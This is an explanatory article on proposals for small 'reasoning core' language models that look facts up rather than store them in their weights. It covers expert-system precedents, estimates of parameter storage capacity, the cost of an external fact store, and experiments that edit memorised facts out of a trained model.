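# Small reasoning models that look facts up instead of storing them

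## What is the small reasoning core, and who has proposed it?

A small reasoning core is a proposed language model that would be good at using language and solving problems but would store few specific facts. When it needed a date, a drug dose or the name of a minister, it would query an external document collection or database and work from the text it retrieved. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea in June 2025 under the name "cognitive core". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar ideal in public at least twice that year. Both men were arguing against the usual practice of training a very large model on much of the internet and relying on it to recall facts from that text. Builders of medical computer programs had already tried to separate reasoning from knowledge in the 1970s, with some success.

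### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training and fixed while the model answers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a huge body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

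Developers do not set out to store facts in a model's weights, but a model that stores them gets a lower loss. Take the sentence "The Thirty Years' War ended in 1648." Knowing English is enough to predict that a year may follow "in", but not which year. If the model gives 1648 a probability of 1 percent (treating the year as one token), the loss is about 4.6; at 90 percent it is about 0.1. When the earlier text holds no clue to the date, training can reduce the loss this much only by storing the date in the weights.

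Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. The weights have no separate row for each fact that someone could find and delete, as a database does. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* teaching page explains that researchers have found some neurons that respond to a single concept, such as the French language, but most neurons seem to take part in several features at once, so it is hard to tell what a model knows from its parameters.

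A model can also get a fact from its context, which is the text available to it when it answers, including the user's prompt and anything a program has added. Answering from the weights alone is called closed-book, and answering with the relevant text supplied is called open-book. Dwarkesh Patel compared how much data a model stores in each case in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview from October 2025. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which for the 70-billion-parameter version leaves roughly 0.07 bits of weight storage per token. When the same model reads a token in its context, it computes and keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for it, some 35 million times as much. This storage ratio exaggerates the gap, because a single token carries far less than 320 kilobytes of information. Karpathy agreed with the direction of the comparison.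 He called what the weights hold "a hazy recollection" of the training documents and likened the context to working memory. He said a model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct answer, and a much better one if the user pastes in the chapter.

A lookup is one query to an outside knowledge store together with the text it returns. The most familiar way to use such a store is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. In other systems, the model writes the query itself partway through its work, and may write several. RAG is one of several ways to fill the context with what the next step needs. Karpathy endorsed the name "context engineering" for this broader practice in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

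### What Karpathy and Altman proposed

Karpathy argues that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the weights with knowledge, and it exposes the network to patterns in text, which builds the internal machinery that a model uses to learn from its context and solve problems. He told Patel that the knowledge is probably holding models back, and that researchers should find ways to remove some of it while keeping the machinery.

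He supported that last point mostly by arguing that memory is a distraction. Language models memorise far more easily than people do, he said, and can recite a random string of characters after training on it once or twice. He considered people's inability to do this an advantage, because it forces them to find general patterns. He also gave an example from writing nanochat, a deliberately compact program for training a chat model. Coding assistants kept pushing him towards a standard component for synchronising graphics processors, although he had written his own routine and did not need it. He blamed this on the assistants remembering too much about how people on the internet usually do things.

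These are intuitions, and he hedged them. The nanochat story may not concern the kind of knowledge that a fact store would hold, because the assistants were following a habit of coding style, and a model that stored few facts about history could have the same habit.

Karpathy guessed that the core would need about a billion parameters, compared with roughly a trillion in the leading models of the time. He thought that in 20 years a person could have a productive conversation with such a model. It might have to look up the answer to a factual question, but it would recognize that it didn't know. Patel was surprised the number was so high, given how quickly small models had been improving. Karpathy replied that the training data were the obstacle. A random document from a pretraining set is mostly junk, he said, so developers need big models to compress the data, and most of that compression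 is "memory work instead of cognitive work". He had no firm argument that a billion was the minimum.

In a July 2024 post that Willison reproduced, Karpathy argued that models have to get larger before they can get smaller. He compared pretraining to a closed-book test of reciting arbitrary internet pages from their first few words, and wrote that doing better is hard because examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. Large models would help rewrite that data into a cleaner form, the next model would train on the result, and so on. In the 2025 interview he added that the final small model would probably learn from a much better model, a method known as distillation. If he is right, a developer who wants a small core still has to pay for a large model that memorised a great deal, and saves money when running the small one.

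Altman reached a similar idea through product design. At a 2025 event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia, someone in the audience asked him how far customers should tailor models to their own needs. In Sequoia's transcript, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), he replies that the ideal is a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context, into which a person puts every conversation, book and email of their life. A company would do the same with its own data, and nobody would retrain the model or customise its weights. He said that OpenAI could not build this yet and that everything else was a compromise.

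He repeated the idea that June at a conference of the data company Snowflake, adding superhuman reasoning, great speed and access to every tool imaginable. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* (2025), he said it would hardly matter whether such a model had the knowledge in it, and he called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous" and expensive. (Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI would be a very tiny* (2025) took the complaint about expense to be about the tiny model itself, which looks like a misreading.)

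Altman would keep all the facts in the context all the time, whereas Karpathy expects the model to fetch them. At Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token, a trillion tokens of context would need about 320 petabytes of working data. A tiny model would keep less per token, but even a thousandth of that is 320 terabytes for each user. Unless someone finds a way to hold a context in far less memory, Altman's ideal in practice also requires a store outside the model and a way to search it.

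*A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong a few weeks before Karpathy's June post, predicted a similar model. This "pure-reasoner" would know less than existing chatbots but reason better, and tools would supply the knowledge it lacked.

### The precedent in expert systems

Expert systems were programs that gave advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules collected from human specialists. Their builders divided them into a knowledge base, which held the rules, and an inference engine, which applied them. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford began developing in 1972 for consultations on infectious disease. Its engine worked backwards from a goal, such as making a diagnosis. It found the rules that could lead to a diagnosis, checked whether their conditions held, and asked the physician about any condition that no rule could settle.

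One reason for building MYCIN was to test whether medical knowledge could be kept out of its inference engine. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a chapter in a 1984 book by the program's builders, describes how Bill van Melle began testing this in the autumn of 1974. He replaced the medical knowledge with fifteen rules based on the section of a Pontiac service manual about diagnosing a faulty car horn. One rule said roughly that if the horn is dead, the relay clicks when the driver presses the button, and a test lamp on a certain wire stays dark, the relay should be replaced. The engine ran, though the horn was an easy case that needed little of MYCIN's machinery for weighing uncertain evidence. The group went on to build EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", which was MYCIN's framework without its medical rules. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van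 Melle, 1979) reported that EMYCIN had served as the basis for consultation systems in several areas of medicine and one of engineering.

A sample session in the 1984 chapter shows the split in use. The user creates a knowledge base about business problems and enters a single rule: a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees should use a large computer. Asked about payroll at IBM, the system recommends a large computer. Asked about an inventory problem at Stanford, it replies that it was unable to make any conclusion. Karpathy hopes a core will respond this way when it lacks a fact. EMYCIN did so automatically, because its engine could answer only from the knowledge base.

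The strongest early case against relying on the reasoning part also came from expert systems. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) stated what they called the Knowledge Principle, that a system is highly competent mainly because of the specific knowledge it has about its field. Their main example was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. For the formula C20H43N, spatial topology alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Atomic valences cut these to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading mass spectra cut them to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry removed only about 200,000 more, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data then left one. A faster search would have been a poor substitute for those last rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that expert systems in general had weak reasoning components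 and drew their power from their knowledge bases.

This principle allows for keeping the knowledge outside the core, as the systems that inspired it did, but it counts against the hope that the core would be the clever part. Lenat and Feigenbaum even suggested that good reasoning strategies are themselves just more knowledge. They also thought that a problem-solver needs a minimum of knowledge even to formulate a task, and that understanding ordinary language takes a very large stock of common sense. In their example, "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York," a reader must know something about statues and air travel to see who is flying. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a writer can take for granted many hundreds of thousands of items of shared knowledge, perhaps a few million. In 1987 people had to enter these items by hand. Pretraining has since made them far easier to acquire,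 but Karpathy wants to strip down pretraining.

### Three versions of the proposal

People do not always mean the same thing by "cognitive core", and evidence for one version can be irrelevant to another.

The most radical version is a core with almost no facts in its weights, which would have to look up that Paris is in France. Karpathy's definition of an intelligent entity "stripped from knowledge" suggests this version, as does Altman's remark that it would not matter whether the model had the knowledge.

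A more moderate version keeps common knowledge in the weights and moves specific facts out. Karpathy fell back on this version when Patel suggested that the core might be far smaller than a billion parameters. He said a practical model needs some knowledge, because one that looked everything up could not think in its head. It should know something like a basic school curriculum and nothing esoteric. Researchers who pretrain models to look facts up aim for something similar by leaving specific facts out of the training loss. The line is hard to draw, since a fact that is esoteric for most users may be basic for a pharmacist.

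The version available today is an ordinary small model with a search tool. In March 2025 Quanta Magazine described the new small models as having at most about 10 billion parameters, and quoted the computer scientist Zico Kolter's view that 8 billion is pretty good for a lot of tasks. Nobody has removed the facts from these models. They were trained in broadly the usual way, often on data that a larger model had prepared, and they remember less because they are smaller. If one of them does well with search, that shows that a small model can be useful, but it is little evidence about whether a model can reason without facts. A poor result would not rule out the bare core either, because an ordinary small model still uses part of its limited capacity to store trivia.

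### What the advocates expect to gain

The most common argument for a small reasoning core is cost. Altman complained of the expense of using models as databases. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke wrote that a large model looking for the most important email in an inbox also multiplies through the weights that store the plot of an anime series and the order of the kings of England. He thought adding a brief summary from a search would be cheaper by multiple orders of magnitude, but he gave no measurement.

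A small model could also run on a personal device. According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), Karpathy's post of June 27, 2025 described a model of a few billion parameters, always on and present by default on every computer. A phone cannot hold a leading model in its graphics memory, and Goedecke estimated that moving the weights in and out would take about 30 seconds per token.

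Karpathy is the main source of the claim that models with less memory would generalise better and cope with problems unlike anything on the internet. Of these gains, only this one is supposed to make a model smarter rather than just cheaper or more convenient. In Altman's version, the model never retrains and new emails and documents join its context, so it would be as up to date as its store.

People in this debate mean different things by control. Altman mostly means customisation, with each person or company supplying its own data to the same fixed model. Goedecke cares about who owns the models, and fears a future in which a few giant laboratories hold all the power because only large models are any good. A third meaning, that people can inspect and correct what a system knows, goes back to expert systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted much of a system's knowledge written out explicitly,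 partly so that other rules could check and debug it. Researchers who now pretrain models to look facts up make a similar argument for their models.

### What has to be true for this to work

The idea assumes that reasoning can be separated from facts. Karpathy himself describes the two as "entangled", and Goedecke, who would like the idea to succeed, doubts it for this reason. People learn a technique from concrete cases and only later apply it generally. If models do too, removing the cases from the training data may remove the technique. Goedecke also raises the possibility that reasoning depends on broad abstractions, such as "animal" as opposed to "dog", which larger models seem to form better than small ones. In that case, a core could fail because it is too small, even if its training data were perfect.

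Advocates also assume that a lookup is an adequate substitute for memory. A person who has never heard of a drug interaction will not think to search for it. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that formulating a task requires a minimum of knowledge, and the same applies to formulating a query. The model has to detect that it is missing information, write a query that the store can match, and then use the retrieved text over whatever its weights suggest. A language model with even vague information about the subject in its weights has to resolve a conflict between the two, which EMYCIN did not.

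The hopes for control also depend on the engine and the store being truly separate, so that editing the store changes what the system knows. MYCIN's builders believed they had kept medicine out of their engine. When they replaced the medical knowledge with knowledge about a car horn, they found several shortcuts in the engine, including code that used "organism" as if it meant "cause". They could find these by reading the program, but nobody can yet read a language model's weights that way.

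## How much space do facts take up in a model, and what would moving them out save?

The argument that a small reasoning core would save resources assumes that facts fill a large share of a big model's weights. Researchers have estimated how much space a fact needs and how much a parameter can hold, which together give a rough estimate of how many parameters it takes to memorise a collection of facts. In the example below, an outside store takes up several times more space than the weights it replaces, but the model does far less computation for each token.

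### Why a founding year cannot be compressed

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes a fact as a triple (e, a, v) of an entity, an attribute and a value, such as a particular university, its founding year, and 1874. The fact is incompressible if nobody can derive the value from other facts or from regularities in language. A multiplication table is compressible because one short procedure generates all of it, but a founding year is not, because knowing a university's country, size and motto does not settle the year.

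A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possible years, and identifying the right one takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. This is Li's estimate for an exact year, but background knowledge can lower it. A model that has learned that a country opened all its universities within one span of 32 years needs only 5 bits to identify the year. No training method can reduce storage below the bits still needed after such hints, because two universities with the same background can have different founding years, and the model has to store something that tells them apart.

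### How many bits a parameter holds

To measure capacity, researchers train models on material with no pattern to learn, so anything a model reproduces must be stored in it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used controlled datasets of facts written as tuples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They found that models could store up to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits.

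In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of random data. The total amount a model memorised rose, then levelled off at a limit proportional to the model's size, about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment on another family of transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and found a limit of only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra trainable weights attached to a finished model. An adapter on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stored at least 2 bits per adapter parameter.

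These figures differ by a factor of more than four, partly because of how long and how well each group trained. In the adapter experiments, for example, a random sequence counted as stored only if the model could encode it in fewer than 704 bits. On a smaller Qwen model with the largest dataset, 16,000 training steps reduced the encoding length of random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, still above the threshold, so the measured capacity was zero. The adapter may have had plenty of capacity that training had not yet used.

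At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. If an encyclopedia fits in 7 billion parameters, it takes up less than 1 percent of a trillion-parameter model, so removing it would save almost nothing.

Ordinary training seems to be much less efficient than that. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections of facts, but the gap of more than a hundredfold probably also reflects inefficient training. Nobody has measured what share of a leading model's weights holds facts, so the saving from removing them is uncertain by a similar factor.

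### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Li used the capacity limit to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. If storing facts takes a minimum number of parameters, a model that knows many obscure facts must be large, so quizzing it on such facts can roughly indicate its size.

The quiz has 1,400 questions, or 1,311 after Li removed ambiguous ones. Many ask when a place or institution was founded. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's subfield and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not.

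Li then scored 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of size. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points. The line accounts for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910).

Using the line in reverse to estimate a model's size gives a wide margin of error. Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent were within a factor of two. The 90 percent prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Some estimates are much further off, such as 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.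 Li suspects that Scout's estimate is low because the model declines to answer too often, and gives the same explanation for why the estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8.

The fit probably overstates how well the method works. Li dropped roughly 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model knew the answer and a larger one did not, so the remaining questions favour larger models by construction. Still, size predicts scores almost as well on SimpleQA, a factual test that Li did not design (R² = 0.904), though that result covers only ten models.

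The more important finding for the reasoning core is that developers have learned to get more reasoning out of the same number of parameters, but not more facts. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

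This is good evidence that reasoning and facts respond differently to better training, as the proposal requires, but weaker evidence that a developer can separate them. Some of the gain on GPQA may come from training on similar questions. Li also suggests thinking of a model's parameters as divided into shares for facts, procedures and language, but the quiz does not locate these shares in any real network.

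### Why a lookup escapes the limit

Houliston and colleagues (2025) argued on theoretical grounds that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can hold in its weights, but not how many it can reach through a tool. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) cites this work as a reason for building a system that answers from a database.

The number of states a model's weights can be in limits how many facts they can store. A model with P parameters that each hold b usable bits has at most 2^(bP) states. If it must memorise F independent facts, each with K possible values, there are K^F possible combinations of values, and the model needs a separate state for each. So bP must be at least F × log₂K, and doubling the number of facts doubles the minimum number of parameters.

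With a tool, the model has to copy the entity's name into a query, choose the attribute, and copy the returned value into its answer. This procedure is the same for a thousand rows as for a billion, so the parameters it needs do not grow with F. Crespin and colleagues argue that, in practice, the size a model needs depends on the number of relations, such as "population of". Their models learn one special token for each relation. For YAGO, a general database with millions of facts, they used 99 relations.

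*T1* (2025) proves a related result for arithmetic. If a learner has to memorise the table to tell whether a + b = c, the amount of information it must retain grows at least as fast as the cube of the range of numbers. A learner that can call a checking tool doesn't need to retain any. Arithmetic is an imperfect stand-in for facts, because a model can learn to add instead of memorising the table, but there is no equivalent shortcut for facts such as founding years.

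The argument for tools depends on assumptions that real systems only partly meet. The facts must be independent, or the model could infer some from others and need less space to store them. The store must contain the fact, and the lookup must return the right row. The model must also know what to look up. Crespin and colleagues note that population is an obvious thing to look up about Paris, but it is much less clear what to look up about "9-hydroxyrisperidone". They address this by inserting a short description of each entity next to its name.

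The argument also doesn't count the store or the software needed to use it. In KARLA, a separate program matches each name to an entry in the database, and a language model with 1.7 billion parameters picks the best match from ten candidates. That model is nearly three times the size of the smallest model that Crespin and colleagues equipped this way, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

### Facts a model has seen and still gets wrong

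The counting argument asks only whether a model can store all its facts perfectly. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, work out how many errors a model must make when it cannot. They imagine N possible questions, each with K possible answers assigned at random. A learner sees the answers to M of them, compresses what it saw into B bits, and then has to answer questions drawn from all N without looking anything up. Its error rate must satisfy

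error ≥ (M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second part covers questions the learner never saw. It can only guess at these, and a guess among K answers is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The first part covers facts it did see. A memory of B bits spread over M facts leaves B/M bits for each, and δ*(r) is the lowest error rate that any code can achieve with r bits per fact. It is the smallest D for which log₂K − h(D) − D × log₂(K − 1) is at most r, where h(D) = −D log₂D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). This formula comes from Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies.

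With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes log₂10, or about 3.32 bits per fact, so a memory of 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If a learner spreads those 160 bits over 50 facts, it must get at least 1.1 percent of them wrong. If it spreads them over 500 facts, the minimum is 65 percent. On a quiz of 5,000 questions, going from 50 facts to 500 still lowers the minimum error slightly, from 89.1 to 87.5 percent, because the learner has seen more of the answers. A learner can keep perfect recall of 48 facts by ignoring the rest, so the bound does not mean that extra training data must do harm.

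Wang and colleagues count only the bits needed to store the answers, and assume the learner already knows which questions it has studied. If it has studied one possible question in a thousand, storing that list would take about 11 more bits per fact, which is more than the founding year takes.

To look for this pattern in real models, they invented entity names, gave each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained adapters of different sizes to learn the pairs. On Qwen3-8B with a mid-sized adapter, the error on facts from the training set was 3 percent with 512 facts, 38 percent with 8,192 and 86 percent with 28,672, close to the 90 percent expected from guessing. An adapter four times larger cut the error at 8,192 facts to 11 percent. Recall was worse when the question was reworded. A different model trained on 8,192 facts missed 33 percent of direct questions and 57 percent of paraphrased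 ones.

These curves have the predicted shape, but the bound probably isn't the cause. The 28,672 digits contain only about 95,000 bits. Allowing another 15 bits per fact to tell the names apart brings the total to about 525,000. Based on Qwen3-8B's layer sizes, even the smallest adapter in the test had about 3 million parameters, which could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits each. The adapters failed well below this theoretical capacity, perhaps because training was short or because the facts interfered with one another. Wang and colleagues treat adapter size only as a stand-in for memory. The tests do show that a model can train on a fact and still get it wrong, and that this becomes more common as the number of facts grows.

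They also compared 8,192 questions with independent answers against 8,192 questions whose answers followed from about 820 base facts. The error rate was 45 percent on the independent questions and 9 percent on the others. A model that can derive facts has fewer to store, whether in its weights or outside them.

### The storage bill for 2.2 billion facts

In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model to look facts up and built it a store large enough to use for this estimate. The store's largest version has about 2.2 billion entries from Wikipedia and a sample of educational web pages. Each entry pairs a short piece of text, such as a name or date, with a vector, a list of numbers used as its search key. The table lists the inputs to the estimate.

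| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the store | 2.2 billion | Reported count |
| Information per entry | 20 bits | Assumption: about 9 for a value such as a year and 11 to record which fact it is |
| Capacity of the weights | 2 bits per parameter | Measured on synthetic facts |
| Size of a parameter | 2 bytes | Assumption: 16-bit storage |
| Size of a search key | 96 bytes | Inferred from the reported compression setting, at one byte per code |
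| Size of the core | 360 million parameters | Reported size of the larger model |

Memorising the entries would take 2.2 billion × 20 = 44 billion bits, which requires 22 billion parameters, or 44 GB. The search keys take 2.2 billion × 96 bytes, or about 211 GB, and the core adds 0.72 GB. The text of the entries and the links to their source documents take up additional space.

Moving the facts out therefore makes the whole system nearly five times larger. The store is wasteful because each key uses 768 bits to locate a fact that contains about 20 bits. But an ordinary dense model uses all of its weights to process every token, and moving the facts out cuts those weights from about 22.4 billion parameters to 0.36 billion, roughly 62 times fewer. The system uses the search keys only when the model makes a lookup.

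The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The facts would need 12 billion parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter and 55 billion at 0.8 bits. If the core needs the billion parameters Karpathy guessed, the computation per token falls 23-fold instead of 62-fold.

A mixture-of-experts model also cuts computation without an outside store, because it sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights. Li found that the total parameters of such models predicted their factual scores better than the parameters active for any one token did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which suggests that the idle blocks still store facts. Compared with a mixture-of-experts model, an outside store saves less computation than the 62-fold figure implies.

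Data takes up storage even when it isn't being used. Feldman and colleagues had to compress their keys from 240 bytes to 96 so that the indexes would fit in memory. No phone has 211 GB of memory, so a personal device would have to use a smaller store or query one over a network. Their default store, which covers only Wikipedia, has 240 million entries and would need about 23 GB at 96 bytes per key, or 58 GB at 240 bytes.

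### Duplicates, delay and context

The estimate of 22 billion parameters is almost certainly too high, because it counts every entry as a separate fact. Feldman and colleagues create an entry for every factual phrase their software marks, and they describe no step that merges repeats across documents. If a thousand web pages give the date of the same battle, the store can hold a thousand entries for it, but a model would need to memorise the date only once. If each distinct fact appears ten times on average, memorising the collection takes 2.2 billion parameters, and moving the facts out of the model reduces the computation per token only about sevenfold.

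Merging the duplicates would shrink the store too, but it would make some facts harder to find. Each key encodes the context in which its fact appeared, so a fact with several keys is easier to find from different contexts. Repetition also helps a model memorise a fact, whereas a store can record it from a single occurrence. Li found that models recall a fact according to how often that particular fact appears in text, so they recall a famous bridge's name more easily than its opening year.

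Lookups also take time. Feldman and colleagues read the search query directly from the model's internal state, which takes about 2.2 milliseconds. A version that wrote the query out in words first, using about 13 tokens on average, took 28.6 milliseconds. Both figures exclude the search itself, whose duration depends mostly on whether the index is on a GPU or a CPU. Their standard index divides the keys into 65,536 groups so that a search can skip most of the groups. If that index held 2.2 billion entries, each group would contain about 34,000 keys. A phone that queried a remote store would add a network delay to every lookup.

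When a model needs a fact that isn't stored in its weights, the fact has to be added to its context. Each lookup adds the returned text and two marker tokens, and the model then restates the fact in its answer. In a sample of Wikipedia text that Feldman and colleagues checked, their software marked a fact about every 16 tokens. If a model looked things up that often and each result were four tokens long, its context would grow by more than a third. The conventional RAG system they used for comparison adds four 100-word passages per question. A longer context takes more memory and may also reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues put lists of facts into models' prompts and asked about facts near the middle, using different wording, the error rate rose with the length of the list.

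## Can fact recall be cut out of a trained model while reasoning survives?

So far the answer is a partial yes. Researchers test this by disabling some of a trained model's weights and measuring which abilities suffer. Disabling a small share of the weights can almost completely stop a model from reciting its training text while leaving its logical reasoning nearly intact. Ordinary facts are harder to remove, and in the most detailed experiment, arithmetic suffered more than recall of those facts.

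### What loss curvature measures

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. They sorted parts of a model's weights by loss curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when a trained model's weights change slightly. A direction of change is a fixed proportion in which some weights go up and others go down. Near the point where training stopped, moving the weights a distance t in one direction raises the loss by roughly ½ct², where c is the curvature in that direction. When c is large, even a small change makes the model's predictions much worse, but when c is close to zero, the weights can move a long way with little effect.

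Earlier work had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because exact recitation depends on precise weight settings and a small change breaks it. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples, which makes the directions used for memorisation look relatively flat. Suppose one direction matters only for reciting a single passage, where its curvature is 500, and another helps with grammar in every passage, with a curvature of 1. Over 10,000 passages, the first averages 0.05 and the second averages 1. A direction that is flat on average is therefore probably used by few examples.

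### How the edit removes flat directions

Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, which let them find passages it had memorised. Computing its exact curvature would take a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. They used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix W at a time:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the numbers entering W (the activations, a) and how strongly the loss responded to the numbers leaving it (the gradients, g).
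2. They averaged these into two smaller matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. The eigenvectors of A are the main patterns in the input, and each has an eigenvalue μ for its strength. The eigenvectors of G are the output patterns that affect the loss, with eigenvalues λ.
3. Each pairing of an output pattern i with an input pattern j is one direction in the weights, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ. The matrix W is a sum of all these pairings, each multiplied by a coefficient.
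4. They ranked the pairings from highest to lowest curvature, kept them until they had 60 percent of the total, set the other coefficients to zero and rebuilt W.

For example, if the λ values are 8 and 2 and the μ values are 5 and 1, the four pairings have curvatures of 40, 10, 8 and 2. The first alone accounts for two-thirds of the total, so the edit would delete the other three.

The final edit changed only layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32, and only two of the three matrices in each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. The ranking doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but Merullo and colleagues used one to choose the layers and the 60 percent threshold.

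### What the edited model could still do

In the recitation test, the model received the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage and had to produce the next 48 exactly. The edit cut its success rate from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. On famous historical quotations, which played no part in the tuning, the rate fell to 16.1 percent. A rival method that learns to suppress a given list of passages left the quotation rate at 60 percent. The table shows the effect on other abilities.

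| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Closed-book facts (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Closed-book trivia (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| The same trivia test with a relevant page supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101% |
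| Average of 27 hard tasks, mostly reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9 | 47.5 | 95% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The edit removed only some of the model's facts, mostly rare ones, and the model kept between 74 and 86 percent of its closed-book accuracy. Accuracy on which person runs which company fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on a country's largest city changed by a few points at most. This is roughly what the moderate version of the reasoning core requires, which keeps common knowledge in the weights and leaves out obscure facts, although nobody designed the edit for that purpose.

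Supplying the text made up for much of the loss. On TriviaQA, providing the relevant page did not help the original model but raised the edited model's score by seven points.

The results on reasoning are good, but slightly less so than the headline range of 95 to 106 percent suggests, because that range covers selected tasks. The gain on true-or-false expressions is about 12 questions out of 250, so it may be chance. Accuracy fell from 70.8 to 62.4 percent on working out whether walking directions lead back to the start, and from 30.0 to 26.8 percent on naming geometric shapes. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

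Merullo and colleagues make no claim to have erased the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

### The trouble with arithmetic

Arithmetic fell further than fact recall. In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent. On university-level questions, it lost about a third of its accuracy in mathematics and none in computer science.

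Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, as people memorise multiplication tables, or it may calculate with precise machinery that is rarely needed for other text. Both would produce flat directions, because few passages need any particular calculation. They cite one study in which language models add numbers using trigonometry and another in which models rely on a collection of narrow rules. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

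Another experiment groups arithmetic with reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes disabling the neurons (individual units of a network) that matter most for one task, then testing other tasks. Disabling neurons found through arithmetic, logic or coding tasks cut performance on other tasks in that group by 32 percent. Neurons for language tasks were more specialised, and disabling them cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4 percent and on everything else by less than 0.5 percent.

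These findings are compatible if a word problem needs shared machinery to set up the arithmetic and narrow weights to do it, since damage to either gives a wrong answer. Removing the narrow weights need not ruin a reasoning core, because a calculator can do the arithmetic. But the flat directions evidently hold more than facts, since the edited model also fell from 62.4 to 39.6 percent at counting the objects in a list, a skill users would expect a reasoning core to have. A developer who cuts these directions has to find out which skills were lost with the facts, then restore them or supply a tool for each. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* asks, as an open question, whether a few useful abilities could be trained back in after the edit.

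### Similar tests on other networks

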